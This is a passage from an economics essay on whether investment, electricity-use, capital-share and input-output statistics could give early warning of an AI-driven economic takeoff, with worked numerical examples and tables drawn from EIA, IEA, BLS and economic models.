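A collapse in AI investment would be hard to see in GDP for the same reason as the boom. If companies stopped buying servers, investment and imports would fall together. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) predicts that the fall in imports would offset much of the direct effect on GDP. It also considers a $3 trillion fall in the stock market. By the estimate it cites, Americans spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so consumption would fall by about $81 billion, or a quarter of a percent of GDP. In Furman's model, if the buildout stopped and share prices stopped rising, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year, although he warns that this is only one model. A disorderly fall in financial markets could do more damage.

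Trade policy can also trigger a warning. In the first quarter of 2025, as businesses stocked up ahead of tariffs, US imports of computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 236 percent. Kommersant links part of the surge in the third quarter of 2026 to a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products, such as wafers, that was due to take effect on December 4. Averaging the figures over a year would remove most of these spikes but would also delay the warning.

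The price of renting AI chips offers a partial check on whether real demand supports an investment boom. Carpinelli and colleagues report rents of at least $6.6 million a year for a fully used rack. A rack that costs $4.5 million to buy and about $200,000 a year to run therefore pays for itself within a year. If rents fell by three quarters from $6.6 million, the payback would take about three years, by which time newer chips might have made the rack obsolete. Cloud companies publish hourly prices on their websites, so this check is much faster than any official series. But it is not independent of the boom, because AI laboratories are among the largest renters, and some of them pay with money from investors who include the cloud companies themselves.

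A crash would not necessarily mean that the alarm had been false. In Caballero's model, overvalued shares must eventually fall. If companies have installed enough capital by then, the economy moves to a lasting state with far more AI and a smaller share of income for workers; otherwise, the boom collapses and the economy returns to where it began. Chips also remain usable after their owners go bankrupt, and a buyer could use them for AI research at a much lower cost. A fall in investment is therefore a reason to expect capacity to grow more slowly, but the existing capacity still matters.

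## Energy use as a warning signal

Investment figures show how much computing capacity companies are buying, but some of the chips may sit idle. Electricity use better reflects how much computing companies actually do. It also avoids several problems with GDP. A kilowatt-hour is the same physical quantity every year, so it needs no deflator, and a data center draws power whether its owner sells the AI's output, keeps it in-house or gives it away.

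Korinek and McKelvey estimated AI computing from electricity use, but they had to start from analysts' projections. The EIA acknowledges that no source comprehensively measures how much energy data centers use, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

### How much electricity data centers use

The most widely cited estimate of American data centers' electricity use comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a Department of Energy lab. It estimated that they used about 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023, excluding cryptocurrency mining, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). One TWh, or a billion kilowatt-hours, supplies about 95,000 average American homes for a year.

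EIA estimates that servers alone used 7 percent of the commercial sector's electricity in 2025. Commercial customers buy a little over a third of US electricity, so servers used roughly 100 TWh. Voltgrid News also cites a study that covers only hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that mostly serve big cloud companies.

The main global estimates of data centre electricity use come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030.

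| What the estimate covers | Electricity per year | Share of US or world total |
|---|---|---|
| All US data centers, 2023 | 176 TWh | 4.4% |
| US servers alone, 2025 | about 100 TWh | over 2% |
| US hyperscale data centers | 82 TWh | about 2% |
| All data centers worldwide, 2025 | 485 TWh | 1.7% |

Differences in scope explain only part of the spread between the American figures. According to Maksimov (2026), in *Information Is Power*, computing equipment accounts for 60 to 95 percent of a data center's demand, and cooling and power supply account for most of the rest. Scaling up EIA's server figure by these shares gives 105 to 170 TWh for whole facilities in 2025. That is less than Lawrence Berkeley's estimate for 2023, even though the industry has grown since then, so the two methods must also produce different results.

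The forecasts differ more. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that data centers would use between 6.7 and 12 percent of US electricity by 2028. The upper end would be more than 500 TWh, while the EIA's lowest projection for servers is 446 TWh in 2050.

None of these totals measures AI alone. The IEA estimates that consumption by AI-focused data centers rose 50 percent in 2025, compared with 17 percent for all data centers.

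### Dilution in the national total

Suppose AI uses 2 percent of a country's electricity and all other use stays constant. If AI's consumption doubles each year, it adds 2 percentage points to the growth of national consumption in the first year and about 4 in the second. If AI's consumption grows 50 percent a year, the effect takes much longer to build up.

| Points added to national growth | AI consumption doubles each year | AI consumption grows 50% a year |
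|---|---|---|
| First year | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Second year | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Third year | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| Fourth year | 14.0 | 3.2 |

Ordinary events can cause swings about as large as the first few figures. US power generation fell by roughly 3 percent in 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and factories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026) reports that EIA expects generation to grow 2.7 percent in 2026 and 1.2 percent in 2027, a change of 1.5 points in a forecast that assumes no major disruption. Weather affects electricity demand more in a single country than worldwide, because regional differences partly cancel out. IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* puts the net effect of weather on electricity demand in the world's buildings in 2025 at less than 10 TWh, even though demand for cooling fell in India and Southeast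 Asia.

An extra 2 points could therefore be mistaken for the effect of a hot summer or a recovery in manufacturing. Four points would be harder to explain away, but by then AI's consumption would have quadrupled. If that consumption grew 50 percent a year, it might not stand out in the total for three or four years. The total also combines growth from different causes. EIA attributes the growth it expects in 2026 and 2027 to data centers and manufacturing together (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*).

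AI's effect is even harder to see in the world total. Global electricity consumption grew 3 percent in 2025, to 28,600 TWh, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Data centers accounted for about 70 of the extra 830 TWh, or a quarter of a percentage point of the 3 percent growth.

State figures are more sensitive than national ones. Hyperscale data centers account for at least 10 percent of the electricity sold in at least four states, according to *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (Aldern 2026). If their use in one of those states doubled in a year, it would add at least 10 percent to the state's electricity consumption. But a single new factory can also noticeably change a state's figures, so a warning system should look for a rise in several of these states at once.

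### Four blind spots

EIA's ten electric power surveys collect data from companies that produce, carry and sell electricity (EIA, 2025). Utilities divide their sales into broad customer classes, and most data centers fall into the commercial class, along with offices, shops and hospitals. Data center operators rarely publish the missing detail themselves. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major operators, which found that only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers separately from the rest of the company.

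A new law should improve the American data. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, reports that the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act makes utilities report their sales to data centers separately. President Trump signed the act on December 3, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). EIA must now add computing sites to Form 861, its annual survey of utilities, as 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) explains. Federal regulators have also approved a register of customers that use 50 megawatts (MW) or more, and utilities must report these customers to it.

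Even a separate customer class for data centers would miss the power they generate themselves, because no utility sells it. EIA's surveys of power producers may record some of it. IEA expects on-site gas plants with 15 to 27 gigawatts of capacity could be powering data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. To be reliable, such plants need 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data center's demand. If the margin is 50 percent and demand is steady, they could supply 90 to 160 TWh a year, or 2 to 4 percent of current US generation. Backup generators also complicate short-term data. Maksimov describes how 60 data centers in Virginia switched to their own generators after a voltage disturbance, which suddenly reduced grid demand even though the sites still had power.

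Contracted capacity has the opposite problem, because it usually exceeds use. The IEA notes that developers often request a larger grid connection than they need at first and add servers gradually. Sites also differ in their load factor, which is average demand as a share of capacity. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) uses Lawrence Berkeley's figures of 50 percent for a hyperscale site and 80 percent for one that trains AI. A 200 MW hyperscale site and a 125 MW training site would therefore each use 100 MW on average. If the owner of the larger site switched it to training and ran it at 80 percent, its consumption would rise by 60 percent without any new construction.

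US statistics do not cover facilities abroad, and an American laboratory can run its models in many countries. Other governments' data offer limited help because open electricity data policies cover only 10 percent of the world's consumption, according to the IEA.

### What EIA's data center surveys collect

In March 2026 EIA launched three voluntary pilot studies, in Texas, Washington state, and the area of Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies there and asked each to report on at least one data center's energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) said the pilots would also ask about on-site generation, and that it planned a second round in at least three more states by the end of September. It also said the results would not be official statistics. As of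 late November, Voltgrid News had found no published results.

On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed Form EIA-872, a national survey of every data center with computing equipment designed to draw at least 1 MW. It expects about 1,400 responses a year and would publish only aggregate data. The notice does not list the questions or specify whether companies must answer, although EIA's letter to Warren had described plans for a mandatory survey.

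The survey would be too slow to give a warning by itself. Public comments close on January 26, 2027, and federal approval for a new survey takes months. EIA plans to collect data in 2027 for the previous year, so the first results will probably not appear before late 2027. A surge that began in January 2026 would show up almost two years later. The survey would be more useful for helping analysts interpret a state's monthly sales figures with confidence, because it would measure how much of the state's commercial demand comes from data centers.

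### A takeoff at constant power

The main weakness of energy as a warning signal is that AI can produce more without using more electricity:

AI output = electricity × computing per unit of electricity × output per unit of computing

Better chips and algorithms allow more AI work to be done with the same amount of electricity, but an electricity meter records only the electricity used. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory with a constant 100 MW supply could do ten times as much of the same work a year later.

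By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, real AI output per unit of computing rose nearly eightfold in 2025. Measuring electricity use would capture neither that gain nor the gain from newer chips, which do more work per watt. Electricity use would be a poor guide to AI output even if algorithms improved much more slowly.

The danger is greatest if AI research begins to sustain its own acceleration, because automated researchers could run on chips that companies have already installed and would not need a new power line.

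However, efficiency gains have not reduced electricity use so far. AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025, even though the energy needed for a given task fell sharply. This was partly because users moved to reasoning and agentic tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. A laboratory with highly productive automated researchers would presumably also want to run more of them.

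However, that demand would take time to show up in electricity data. If training sites already run at 80 percent of capacity, they can raise consumption by at most a quarter before someone installs more equipment. Electricity use would probably give a signal over the following years, but research could have accelerated a great deal by then. The signal's usefulness therefore depends mainly on how much research could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. If laboratories need far more computing for experiments, as some skeptics of a software-only takeoff argue, they will also need more power, and energy data will give more warning.

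Detailed electricity data might show what the chips are doing. Maksimov explains that demand from training can spike or drop in under a second, as the system alternates between calculating and saving its progress. Demand from inference is steadier and follows users' daily habits. Grid operators with fast enough meters could in principle spot a shift from one to the other. Automated researchers would be harder to recognize, because running them is also inference. They might stand out by running through the night, but any large batch of routine jobs could look the same. Data centers are also increasingly installing batteries that smooth out their demand.

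### An industrial takeoff

Energy use is a much better guide to a takeoff in which AI-controlled machines build factories, vehicles and more machines. Christiano's threshold is output doubling in four years, or growing about 19 percent a year. If electricity use kept pace, the United States would need about 830 TWh more in the first year. That is nearly five times what all US data centers used in 2023, and about seven times the increase EIA expects for 2026. Even if each unit of output needed 5 percent less electricity every year, consumption would grow 13 percent a year.

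The IEA estimates that AI-driven growth would have a much smaller effect, raising world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 percent, because most of the growth would be in knowledge-intensive services and rich countries. But that estimate assumes AI speeds up the existing economy, so it would not apply if robots were rapidly expanding heavy industry.

Normal energy growth is therefore strong evidence that no industrial takeoff is under way, but weak evidence about what is happening inside laboratories. The July 2026 readings in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* fit this interpretation. They were neutral for primary energy and mildly positive for electricity generation.

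Power shortages could make even an industrial takeoff hard to see in energy consumption. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* notes that a company can have a data center running in two to three years, while the wider energy system takes longer to plan and build. If power plants can't keep up, consumption will rise slowly however much electricity the machines' owners want. Equipment orders would then be more informative than consumption. Gas turbine orders rose 70 percent worldwide in 2025, although ordinary growth in demand accounts for some of that.

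### Connection requests, satellite images and electricity use

| Signal | When it moves | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to connect to the grid | Before construction, often years before the site runs | Speculative projects and oversized requests |
| Satellite images of sites | When developers clear land, then as they build | Empty or partly filled buildings |
| Total electricity use | After the servers start running | Weather, industry and on-site generation |

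Connection requests move first but are the least reliable signal, because a developer commits to much less by requesting power than by building. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) describes a filing in which the Department of Energy called for continuous tracking of whether projects enter service or are delayed, reduced or canceled. Analysts could use that record to discount new requests based on the share of earlier ones that developers completed. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that utilities and states are also introducing charges and other measures to deter speculative projects. These measures should eventually make requests a better signal, but in the meantime requests could fall sharply because of the new rules, even if AI companies were building as fast as before.

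Satellite images come later but show actual construction, including outside the United States, which the Census Bureau's spending figures don't cover. They also show on-site power plants, so they help with two of the blind spots in electricity statistics. The IEA used them to check American plans for on-site gas generation at data centers and found that developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the projects. It also found that the capacity of "AI factories", data centers designed specifically for AI, had more than tripled in 18 months. That rate would more than double capacity each year, while electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50 percent in 2025. The categories and dates don't match exactly, but such a gap would be expected if companies finish buildings before they fill them.

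A government could use requests for grid connections to decide which sites to photograph, the images to estimate when those sites will open, and electricity data to check whether the servers are running. It might then get a year or more of warning before a large increase in computing capacity, but it would get no warning of a software advance that made existing data centers far more productive.

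## The capital share as a warning signal

Electricity data can show that chips are busy, but not whether they are doing work that firms used to pay people to do. Income data might show that. Apart from some taxes, every dollar of value added goes either to workers as pay or to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other assets. The owners' part is the capital share. If machines could do every job and firms could keep building more of them, the capital share would approach 100 percent.

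Trammell points out in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that in every standard model of automation, the machines' owners collect most of the income once machines can do everything people can and outnumber them, just as non-Italians together earn more than Italians. But a warning system needs capital's share of income to start rising well before that point. Whether it does depends on how easily firms can use capital in place of labor.

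### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution (σ). It is the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when wages rise 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) gives the example of firms that use 20 percent more equipment per worker when relative wages rise 10 percent, which makes σ about 2.

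In the standard production function with a constant σ, the split of income follows a simple rule:

capital income / labor income = c × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

K is the stock of capital, L is the number of workers, and c is a constant that depends on technology. If σ is above 1, the exponent is positive and capital's share rises as capital accumulates, but if σ is below 1, the share falls.

Suppose capital earns 40 percent of income, so the ratio of capital to labor income is 40/60, or 0.67, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. With σ at 1.5, the exponent is 1/3, so the ratio is multiplied by 10^(1/3), or 2.15. It rises to 1.44, and the capital share rises to about 59 percent. With σ at 0.6, the exponent is −2/3, so the ratio falls to 0.14 and the capital share to about 13 percent. The share falls in this case because each unit of capital earns only about 1/46 as much relative to a worker as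 before, which outweighs the tenfold increase in capital.

| Capital per worker | σ = 0.6 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 times | 30% | 40% | 46% | 51% |
| 10 times | 13% | 40% | 59% | 76% |
| 100 times | 3% | 40% | 76% | 93% |

Better machines have the same effect as more machines, so the capital share could move before the capital stock grew much. But it might move slowly. Christiano's slow takeoff requires growth of about 19 percent a year. If capital per worker grew that fast and σ were 1.5, the capital share would rise from 40 to 41.4 percent in the first year.

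### Would AI raise the elasticity?

Most evidence puts σ below 1 today. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. The review found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. They also note that among the most advanced economies, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. The direction of innovation also suggests that σ is below 1. If a hundred workers worked alongside a thousand equivalent robots, making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. Yet most inventions save labor, presumably because labor is the bottleneck.

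The economist Thomas Piketty took the opposite view in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), predicting that capital's share would rise as wealth accumulated. In *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital* (2014), Rognlie objected that Piketty had inferred a high σ by assuming that the real price of capital stayed constant, when rising prices explained much of the growth in capital's value.

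Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Accumulating capital has tended to lower its return and raise wages because tools have needed workers to use them, and a third hammer adds little when a worker has only two hands. Robots that need no operators would stay useful as they multiplied. On this view, σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, will rise above 1 once machines are capable enough. Past estimates of σ can't rule that out because they describe machines that needed operators.

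Albrecht accepts that AI could make it easier to substitute machines for workers and raise the capital share, but he disputes that the share would reach 100 percent. That would require either machines that are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital that accumulates without limit. For accumulation to continue, the return on one more machine must always exceed the cost of wear and obsolescence plus the return savers demand. Rapid progress makes this harder, because each new generation of chips lowers the value of the last. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, another machine must earn more than 33 percent a year, however many already exist. Albrecht thinks the capital share might settle at 50, 60 or 70 percent. He adds that the AI policy writer Séb Krier reached much the same conclusion.

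At the rents Carpinelli and colleagues report, a fully used rack of today's AI servers pays for itself within a year, which easily meets Albrecht's condition. But those rents reflect scarcity, and the condition has to hold after the scarcity ends. Natural resources would not necessarily stop the capital share from rising. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, land always receives 5 percent of income, and full automation still raises the capital share from 33 to 95 percent.

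Demand for human services could set a lower ceiling on the capital share. Trammell and Korinek point out that people still spend money on horses and sailboats long after engines replaced them, and they cite Korinek's conjecture that customers may continue to want people for childcare, sports and religious services. If such services took a steady 30 percent of spending and all of that money went to workers, the capital share could not exceed 70 percent.

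For a warning system, the ceiling on the capital share matters less than when σ passes 1, because even a rise in the share from 40 to 50 percent would be a large signal. Nobody can directly observe when σ passes 1. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates the rising capital share as strong evidence of transformation in its tracker, but it left σ off its list of indicators because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret.

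### The record-low US labor share

American workers' share of nonfarm business output was already down to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The remaining 47.2 percent includes profits, depreciation, interest, and taxes on production and imports, so higher tariffs can also lower the labor share.

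A broader measure covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay and benefits. These made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year 2026 is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half.

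Most of the decline in the labor share happened before modern AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts a peak of 66.2 percent in late 1960. The share was still 63.9 percent at the start of 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*), but since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026).

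Economists disagree about why labor's share has fallen. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, earlier automation and changes in how businesses record their income. The capital share has also moved in long swings. Trammell and Patel put its historical range in rich countries at 20 to 40 percent, and Raval, reviewing Piketty's evidence, describes a cycle lasting about a century. An extrapolated trend is therefore a poor baseline, and a low labor share alone is weak evidence of AI's effects.

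The most recent fall in labor's share seems to be due more to prices than to a wave of automation. The labor share equals labor cost per unit of output divided by the price of a unit. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, unit labor costs in the business sector rose 1.4 percent and output prices rose 4.7 percent, so labor's share fell by about 3 percent, or roughly 1.7 percentage points. That is more than the 1.4-point change in the first year of the hypothetical takeoff above. But nonfarm output per hour rose only 2.2 percent, close to its average of 2.1 percent since 1947, and hours worked rose slightly. If machines had been replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should have grown much faster.

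The third quarter came closer to that pattern. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent while unit labor costs fell 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But business productivity growth had also reached 4.5 and 5.2 percent in mid-2025 before slowing to 0.6 percent in early 2026. According to Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the gains so far predate AI.

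Revisions add to the uncertainty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first estimated the labor share for the fourth quarter of 2025 at 53.8 percent, then a record low. It later raised that estimate to 54.4 percent and announced a new low of 54.1 percent for the next quarter, according to Sethi (2026) in *Productivity*. It then cut the new figure to 53.7 percent. Both revisions, of 0.6 and 0.4 points, were larger than the 0.3-point drop first reported between the two quarters.

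### What the measured share includes

The income of the self-employed is partly pay for their work and partly a return on what they own, and no record separates the two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that they earn the same hourly pay as employees in the same sector. If that rate is $50, a self-employed programmer who works 2,000 hours counts as earning $100,000 from labor, whatever she actually makes. If AI tools raise her income from $120,000 to $360,000, the whole increase counts as capital income. If AI instead pushes a former employee into freelance work that brings in $20,000 for the same hours, he still counts as earning $100,000 from labor. Widespread displacement into poorly paid freelancing could therefore make the labor share look higher than it is.

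Owners of incorporated businesses can shift income the other way. If the owner of a small consultancy starts taking $100,000 as profit instead of salary, labor's share falls even though she does the same work.

US wage records generally count pay in company stock when an employee exercises an option or takes full ownership of the shares, which can be years after the work. An AI researcher might receive shares worth $200,000 that are worth $1 million by the time she fully owns them. The records would then show $1 million of pay in a single year, so a surge in AI share prices could raise measured labor income just as AI was starting to replace workers. Any later gain on the shares counts as neither labor nor capital income, because national accounts leave out capital gains.

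Depreciation matters more for chips than for most assets because chips lose their value quickly. If an economy has output of $100, of which $60 goes to workers and $40 to capital, including $15 to replace worn-out equipment, the gross capital share is 40 percent. The net share, which leaves out depreciation, is $25 of $85, or 29 percent. If AI then adds $10 of output, all of which goes to the owners of chips that lose $8 of value a year, the gross share rises to 45 percent, but the net share rises only to 31 percent.

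The gross share is the better guide to how much production depends on machines, while the net share is closer to what the machines' owners can spend or save. The two shares can move in opposite directions. Rognlie shows that net σ is lower than gross σ. Net σ equals gross σ multiplied by the ratio of the net capital share to the gross share. In the starting economy above, a gross σ of 1.2 becomes a net σ of about 0.9, so as capital accumulated, its gross share would rise and its net share would fall.

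Market power can raise the capital share without any automation, because the accounts treat profits from high prices the same way as profits from productive machines. A company that sells a chip for $30,000 when it costs $10,000 to make adds $20,000 to capital income, even if the chip replaces no workers. In the second quarter of 2026, profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose at an annual rate of 43 percent, and those corporations' workers put in more hours. The profit increase was the fastest since the second quarter of 2021, before chatbots came into wide use.

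Counting research and software as investment also raises the measured capital share. Suppose a firm sells $100 of goods, pays its staff $70, including $10 to in-house researchers, and keeps $30. Its capital share is 30 percent. If statisticians start to count the research as an investment worth $10, output becomes $110 and capital income $40. The capital share rises to 36 percent, although nobody's pay has changed. If the firm then moves staff into research until researchers account for $35 of the $70 payroll, while sales stay at $100, the capital share reaches 48 percent.

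BEA applies the same rule to past years, so the change of method doesn't create a jump in the official series. But the rule's effect on the capital share grows as research and software become more important. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that software and research are a rising share of private business assets, which would raise the measured capital share even if AI replaced no workers.

### Why the share could move late or in the wrong direction

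Even a better-measured capital share would not give early warning of a takeoff if human work remained a bottleneck. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that demand for labor could then soar and labor's share could rise, because scarce inputs command higher prices.

The ten-task economy used earlier to explain weak links shows how misleading this could be. In that economy, each task's share of income is inversely proportional to the amount of it that is done. Suppose machines do five tasks and people do the other five, with one unit of each task done, so machines and people each earn half the income. AI then lets machines supply ten units of every task they can do. As machines take over more tasks, workers spread their five units of labor over the remaining ones.

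| Tasks machines can do | Output (start = 1) | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 5, before AI | 1.0 | 50% |
| 5, with AI | 1.8 | 9% |
| 6 | 2.6 | 16% |
| 7 | 4.0 | 28% |
| 8 | 6.3 | 50% |
| 9 | 9.1 | 82% |

The capital share collapses at first because machine work becomes plentiful and cheap. It returns to its starting level only when machines do eight of the ten tasks and output has risen more than sixfold. GDP would give an earlier warning in this economy. In practice, machine capacity would grow more gradually, so the initial drop would be smaller, but the share could still fall or stay flat through much of a takeoff.

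Wages would be no more reliable as a signal. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages can rise rapidly even as labor's share of income shrinks. For example, if output rose fivefold while labor's share fell from 60 to 24 percent, total pay would still double.

Trammell and Korinek also describe a case in which growth takes off but the split of income stays the same. Machines build more machines without human help, but making consumer goods still requires people, and labor receives a fixed percentage of the income from those goods. Consumption then grows quickly as machines multiply. Trammell and Korinek regard this as a special case because it requires σ in the consumer industries to be exactly 1, but a value near 1 would still make the national share move very slowly. A share calculated along the supply chain for machines might show the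 change sooner.

Competition can pass the gains from automation to customers before they build up as profit. Consider the earlier example of a company that replaces a $10,000 human-resources service with $10 of AI. Suppose the provider's $10,000 all went to its staff, and the company's own $40,000 of value added was $25,000 in pay and $15,000 in profit. Capital's share of their combined value added is 30 percent before the switch. It rises to 50 percent if the company keeps the saving, then falls to 37.5 percent if competition forces the company to cut its prices by the full amount. If the provider's former staff find new jobs at similar pay, most of the remaining increase disappears. A successful wave of automation may therefore raise the capital share only temporarily.

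The capital share is least useful for detecting a takeoff inside AI laboratories. Researchers' salaries and stock awards count as labor income, so a race to hire them would raise the labor share, if it had any visible effect. Replacing them would lower it slightly. Nonfarm businesses produce about $25 trillion a year, roughly three quarters of the $33 trillion GDP. If laboratories replaced researchers who earned $5 billion a year and kept the savings as profit, the labor share would fall by 0.02 percentage points. The upward revision to the labor share for the fourth quarter of 2025 was thirty times as large.

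## Trade between AI firms as a warning signal

The national capital share combines the few industries that AI might automate first with all the others. Figures on what industries buy from one another could reveal automation closer to the industries where it starts. If machines increasingly make things for other machines, sales between firms should grow faster than sales to households, and firms along the supply chain should spend a smaller share of their income on pay.

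GDP leaves out most sales between firms. Gross output includes them, but only as a total for each industry. Input-output tables also record which industry bought from which.

### How an input-output table works

Suppose an economy has two industries. The machine industry makes equipment, parts and AI services, and the service industry makes everything else.

| | Used up by machine industry | Used up by service industry | Bought as new equipment | Bought by households | Total |
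|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of machine industry | $30 | $40 | $20 | $10 | $100 |
| Sales of service industry | $20 | $40 | $0 | $140 | $200 |
| Wages | $20 | $80 | | | $100 |
| Income to capital | $30 | $40 | | | $70 |
| Total | $100 | $200 | $20 | $150 | |

The first two rows show who buys each industry's output. The first two columns show what each industry does with the money: it pays suppliers and workers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. An industry's row and column therefore have the same total. *Productivity propagation with networks transformation* (2019) states the two balances formally:

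sales = sales to other producers + sales to final users

sales = purchases from producers + wages + income to capital

GDP is $170, measured either by final purchases ($20 of equipment and $150 of household spending) or by incomes ($100 in wages and $70 to capital). Households account for half of the $300 in total sales. The simplest warning signal would be a steady fall in households' share of total sales.

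GDP includes some trade between machines, because a robot that one factory sells to another counts as investment. It leaves out the electricity, parts and AI answers that factories use up.

The ratio of total sales to GDP can also affect growth. In the simplest example in *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018), one industry sells to households and buys its supplies from another, which uses only labor. If the first industry's costs are 60 percent labor and 40 percent supplies, total sales are 1.4 times GDP. If both industries become 2 percent more productive each year, household consumption grows 2.8 percent a year, because the final product benefits from both improvements. If labor fell to 10 percent of those costs, the ratio would be 1.9 and growth 3.8 percent. A longer supply chain can thus speed up growth even if productivity grows no faster in either industry.

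### The network-adjusted capital share

In the two-industry economy, capital receives $30 of the machine industry's $50 of value added, or 60 percent. This figure leaves out the people who work for the industry's suppliers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* includes them by using the network-adjusted private capital share, which is the part of a dollar spent on a product that becomes income to capital anywhere in the supply chain.

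Of each dollar spent on machines, 30 cents goes directly to capital, 20 cents to wages and 50 cents to suppliers. The suppliers split their 50 cents in the same way as the rest of their sales, which gives capital another 13 cents, and their own suppliers do the same with what they receive. Two equations add up all the rounds at once, where m is the network-adjusted share for machines and s is the one for services:

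m = 0.30 + 0.30m + 0.20s

s = 0.20 + 0.20m + 0.20s

The solution is 54 percent for machines and 38 percent for services. The figure for machines is lower than the machine industry's own 60 percent because the service firms that supply the industry employ more people.

Now suppose the machine industry replaces all its workers and its owners keep the $20 of wages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
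| Capital share, whole economy | 41% | 53% |
| Network-adjusted share, machines | 54% | 85% |
| Network-adjusted share, services | 38% | 46% |

The share for machines rises by 31 percentage points, while the national share rises by 12. The difference would be much greater in the United States, where the industries that make computers, communications equipment and semiconductors produce only about 3 percent of manufacturing output, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?*. Automating them completely would barely change the national share.

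Even with no workers of its own, the machine industry reaches only 85 percent because it still buys services from firms that employ people. It would reach 100 percent only if those suppliers, and everyone who supplied them, also employed nobody. Machines could then produce more machines without any human work, although people might still do most of the jobs in the rest of the economy. In the models Trammell and Korinek review, this self-replication dramatically raises growth.

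A value close to 100 percent would not be enough, because the last few human tasks would be the kind of weak links Jones and Tonetti describe. At 98 percent, each dollar of machines still contains 2 cents of labor. If output grew fiftyfold with the same methods, the labor bill would equal the industry's entire original sales, and eventually there would not be enough workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab therefore transforms the share so that changes near 100 percent count for more. A rise from 98 to 99 percent, which halves the remaining labor, counts as much as a rise from 50 to 67 percent.

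In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no movement toward such a loop. The share for electronics manufacturing was flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any sector was flat and below its peak from earlier this century. The lab rated both as neutral evidence, but it rated the rise in the ordinary capital share as strong evidence of transformation. This suggests that machines building machines did not cause that national rise.

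Like the ordinary capital share, the measure rises when a chip maker simply charges more. Imports also complicate it, because a US table records what an American company paid for a Taiwanese chip but not how the chip's maker divided the money between wages and profits. An analyst has to assume a split or find a matching foreign table.

### How fast a closed loop could grow

Input-output tables can also help estimate the speed of an industrial takeoff. In the two-industry example, delivering $1 of new machines requires $1.54 of sales by the machine industry and $0.38 by the service industry, or $1.92 in total. If every dollar of annual sales requires $2 of equipment, producing $1 of new machines a year takes $3.85 of equipment. If production needed no labor, the stock of machines could therefore grow by about 26 percent a year, before subtracting wear.

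*AI industrial takeoff part 1* does a similar calculation for the whole economy, using government tables. According to its sequel, *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, the result is that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year with current technology. But today's US economy produces too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and raw metal, to grow that fast. It would first have to change what it makes. Energy production would be the slowest critical industry to expand.

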